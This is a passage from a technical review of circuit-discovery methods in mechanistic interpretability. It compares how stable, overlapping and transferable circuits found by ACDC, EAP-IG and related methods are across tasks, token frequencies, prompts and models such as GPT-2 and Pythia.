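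The 4.1% figure alone overstates the experiments' evidence against a common mechanism. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, which is about half the actual overlap. In 20 further searches, all with the overlap penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. A circuit of only those 11 edges gave the right name more than 90% of the time.

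Within the 11, Chen and colleagues found three edges that picked the right name 86.7% of the time. They lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the names it attends to, so it is odd to find it doing the task alone. A likely explanation is that with nothing reaching its queries and keys, the head attends evenly to all positions. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. In the full model, the head attends mostly to "Mary". If this explanation is right, the three edges do the task differently from GPT-2.

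How similar the circuits are also depends on what they must preserve. When Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning on IOI with different random seeds, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.34 if circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, but only 0.06 if they just had to select the right name. At least some of the variety therefore comes from using an easy test that many different subgraphs can pass.

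### Circuits for rare and common tokens

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether models use different circuits for rare and common tokens. In their main task, each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue the repeated sequence by predicting the target.

They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They obtained 75 circuits by running ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time, in each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

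The circuits for different bands differed reliably, but two circuits for the same band differed almost as much. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also larger. The table shows how much the circuits overlap and what the band-specific edges do. The "strict core" contains the edges found in all five conditions. The two "gain" columns show how much adding the edges found for only one band raises accuracy on that band and on the other conditions.

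| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by strict core | Gain, same band | Gain, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 0.756 | 0.733 |

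Edges that ACDC selected only for rare words helped almost as much with common words, and vice versa. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but perform the same function. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict core recovered much less, especially in the largest model, so the shared mechanism isn't a small set of edges that every search finds.

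Whole circuits sometimes substituted for each other better in one direction than in the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their explanation is plausible because the asymmetry mostly reversed on a second task, subject-verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

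They also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts, both within and across bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the donor prompt's answer at least 94% of the time in both cases. This is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it seems, because the best layer for the swap was often near the end of the model, where the stream may already contain the answer. The swap would then work even if earlier layers had computed that answer differently for rare and common words.

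### A control with two known mechanisms

To check whether these tests could detect circuits that were not interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated which rule applied. Under the first, the correct answer was the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the second, the answer came from a table the model had memorised, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

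Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the later MLP blocks did the opposite, so these six used different components for the two rules. ACDC's circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms this distinct, although those in an ordinary language model may be harder to separate.

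The main result is also limited to one model family, two fairly simple tasks and one kind of input variation. ACDC kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once, so two circuits that use the same edge at different positions could look identical. The study also did not test whether features within a component specialise.

The remaining advantage on a circuit's own band is also hard to dismiss entirely. It was small but statistically significant in all five models. It disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, which they take as evidence that the original ablation had caused it. But zero ablation reduced accuracy to near chance in the models with at least 410 million parameters, so any advantage would have been hard to see. When average activations were used instead, edges in Pythia-1.4B benefited other conditions only 66% as much as their own,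 though this difference wasn't significant either.

### Keeping edges or whole nodes

The strict core would have done much better under a node-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level. An edge-level evaluation keeps the original values only on the selected edges, whereas a node-level evaluation keeps them on all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one. For a first-layer head in GPT-2 small, selecting one outgoing edge would restore 408 others.

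In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core was 12% accurate at edge level and about 97% accurate at node level, an increase of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the strict core's accuracy increased by 22 points. The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B were already about 88% accurate at edge level, so a node-level test could have added at most about 12 points.

Node-level evaluation can therefore fail to reveal that a circuit is missing most of the necessary edges, so it is a poor test of a method meant to identify edges. However, Miller and colleagues' results for the hand-made IOI circuit show that node-level evaluation doesn't raise every score.

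### Different signals into the same head

ACC++ finds a separate circuit for each prompt, which lets researchers group prompts by how the model handles them. Franco and colleagues did this for IOI prompts in both name orders and 15 wordings. The correct answer is the second name in one order and the first in the other, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to".

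They represented each circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with the direction in which the signal travels, and grouped circuits that overlapped heavily. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups based on wording.

The name mover 9.9 appeared in both of GPT-2's groups but received very different signals at the final position in each. When the answer came second, the signals seemed to mark it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, their labels described more general cues, such as a word that completes a structure. Franco and colleagues conclude that the same head uses different mechanisms to find the name.

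A simpler possibility is that the head uses a single matching rule for both orders. The signals for the two orders had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. If "first" and "second" are opposite ends of one direction, one rule could cover both, because reversing the signs at both the destination and the source leaves an attention score unchanged. This would fit the reversible position signal that Wang and colleagues found. The automatic labels are only suggestive and can't rule it out.

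Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, although circuits for different languages shared many components. More closely related languages tended to have more similar circuits, but English, Spanish, French and Portuguese give only six pairs to compare.

These results are compatible with the Pythia study because Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edges and tested whether the circuits produced the right output, while Franco and colleagues compared the signals within edges, which they had selected for their effect on attention. Suppose two circuits contain the same ten edges, each carrying a signal in one direction, and only four of the directions match. The overlap is 1 if we count only edges, but 0.25 if we count each edge together with its direction, since the circuits then share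 4 of 16 distinct pairs.

The prompts also varied in different ways. Replacing a common word with a rare one leaves the sequence to be copied in the same place, whereas changing the name order changes the answer's position. One could test whether the ABBA and BABA signals (named for the two orders) serve the same function by transferring them between prompts and checking whether head 9.9 still attends to the right name. Franco and colleagues did not report such a test.

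### One circuit for two mechanisms

A search can also return one circuit when the model uses two mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran EAP-IG on a mix of prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model has to remember which object is in which box.

| Prompts used to find the circuit in Llama-3.1-8B | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
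|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task, but the mixed circuit worked on both. Both single-task circuits contained 28% of the mixed circuit's edges, while 15% appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit represents a single mechanism.

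Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within tasks. They created variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on other variants. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7, four of which were IOI pairs.

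The seven pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. The results also suggest that the broad transfer in Pythia depended partly on how little the prompts changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth.

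Their proposed solution is to group the prompts before searching for circuits.

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt with EAP-IG.
2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the prompt's total score.
3. Compress the resulting lists of edges and group similar ones with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Find one circuit for each group.

In principle, this method can infer the number of circuits in a task from the data. On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2, it formed seven groups, none of which combined the two tasks. But the prompts came from six variants, which the groups matched only partly. Within single tasks, the automatic rule produced too many groups, so Rai and colleagues set the number to match the known variants.

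For the seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction, the method mostly put the two variants into different groups. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants, while random groups showed a split in two. On the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. It can suggest where a task contains two very different mechanisms, but it can't yet reliably count how many mechanisms a task contains.

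### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits stay the same across prompts for one task and differ between tasks. For each prompt, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They did the same with individual MLP neurons, on six tasks in five models.

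With whole components, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. But these consistent circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The difference under RelP was 5.4 points.

This is probably because the circuits shared many MLP blocks. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuit. A block can be essential to IOI because it is essential to almost everything the model does, so finding it in the circuit does little to explain how the model chooses between two names.

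Analyzing individual neurons gave the opposite result. Ablating a task's own neurons did much more damage than ablating another task's, but the task circuit covered only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. Two prompts for the same task can therefore look unrelated at the level of neurons, even though different tasks can look alike at the level of whole components. The number of circuits a task seems to have depends partly on how finely one divides the model.

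Li and Subramani also compared methods, and changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Variation from the choice of prompts

Even a single method can give different circuits when the prompts change slightly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by drawing 100 bootstrap samples of the original prompts and running EAP-IG on each. The average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits was 0.561 across three tasks and three models.

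Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation is half the average, 100 independent prompts leave the average uncertain by about 5%. That should rarely displace the strongest edges, but it can easily change which weaker ones pass a cutoff. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap score counts all edges equally, so it could miss a stable core when the weaker edges around it change.

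The settings also mattered, but some of the most striking differences are between circuits that reproduce the model very poorly. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, different settings gave circuits with only 3 to 12 edges, which disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. A seven-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit shared two edges, an overlap of 0.18. This shows that the procedure is unstable, but not that two circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour would differ as much.

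Instability also does not prove that several circuits are valid. More prompts or better estimates might make the results converge on one circuit. But if the model has several equally valid circuits, no amount of data will identify a unique one. Méloux and colleagues make this distinction, and tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 across 100 or more resampled datasets before calling a circuit stable.

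### Comparing circuits with little overlap

Low overlap between two methods' circuits does not by itself show that either method is wrong. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG had an overlap of 0.28, but even two ACDC runs on the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. Repeating each method shows how much disagreement to expect from that method alone.

Running the circuits is more informative than measuring their overlap. At the same size, the ACDC circuits in Pythia-1.4B were 88% accurate and the EAP-IG circuits 2%. This is evidence that EAP-IG selected a poor set of edges at that size. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that it may leave edges disconnected because it ranks each one separately. EAP-IG reached 60% with five times as many edges, so the 2% result doesn't show that its ranking was useless.

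Transfer can then show whether two faithful circuits do the same job. Researchers would find a circuit under each of several conditions and test it under all the others, keeping only its selected edges. The circuits should be of similar size, since a larger one may transfer better because it contains more of the model. Overlap is a poor substitute for this test. In the study by Rai and colleagues, median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred only one way.

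Repeating the extraction helps separate stable edges from accidental ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. If two methods still disagree about those edges, sampling noise is less likely to be the reason.

None of this establishes whether the model has two separate routes or one route that different subgraphs can approximate. One can test this by removing each circuit from the full model. If the model has two separate routes and either is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one should leave the behaviour intact, and removing both should destroy it.

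Existing results give little evidence that the circuits are separate routes. When Chen and colleagues removed the first of their two IOI circuits, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. In Pythia, removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero. The missing edges may have included a small part that every circuit needs, or the ablation may have disrupted the edges that remained. Removing only the edges that two circuits do not share would help distinguish these explanations.
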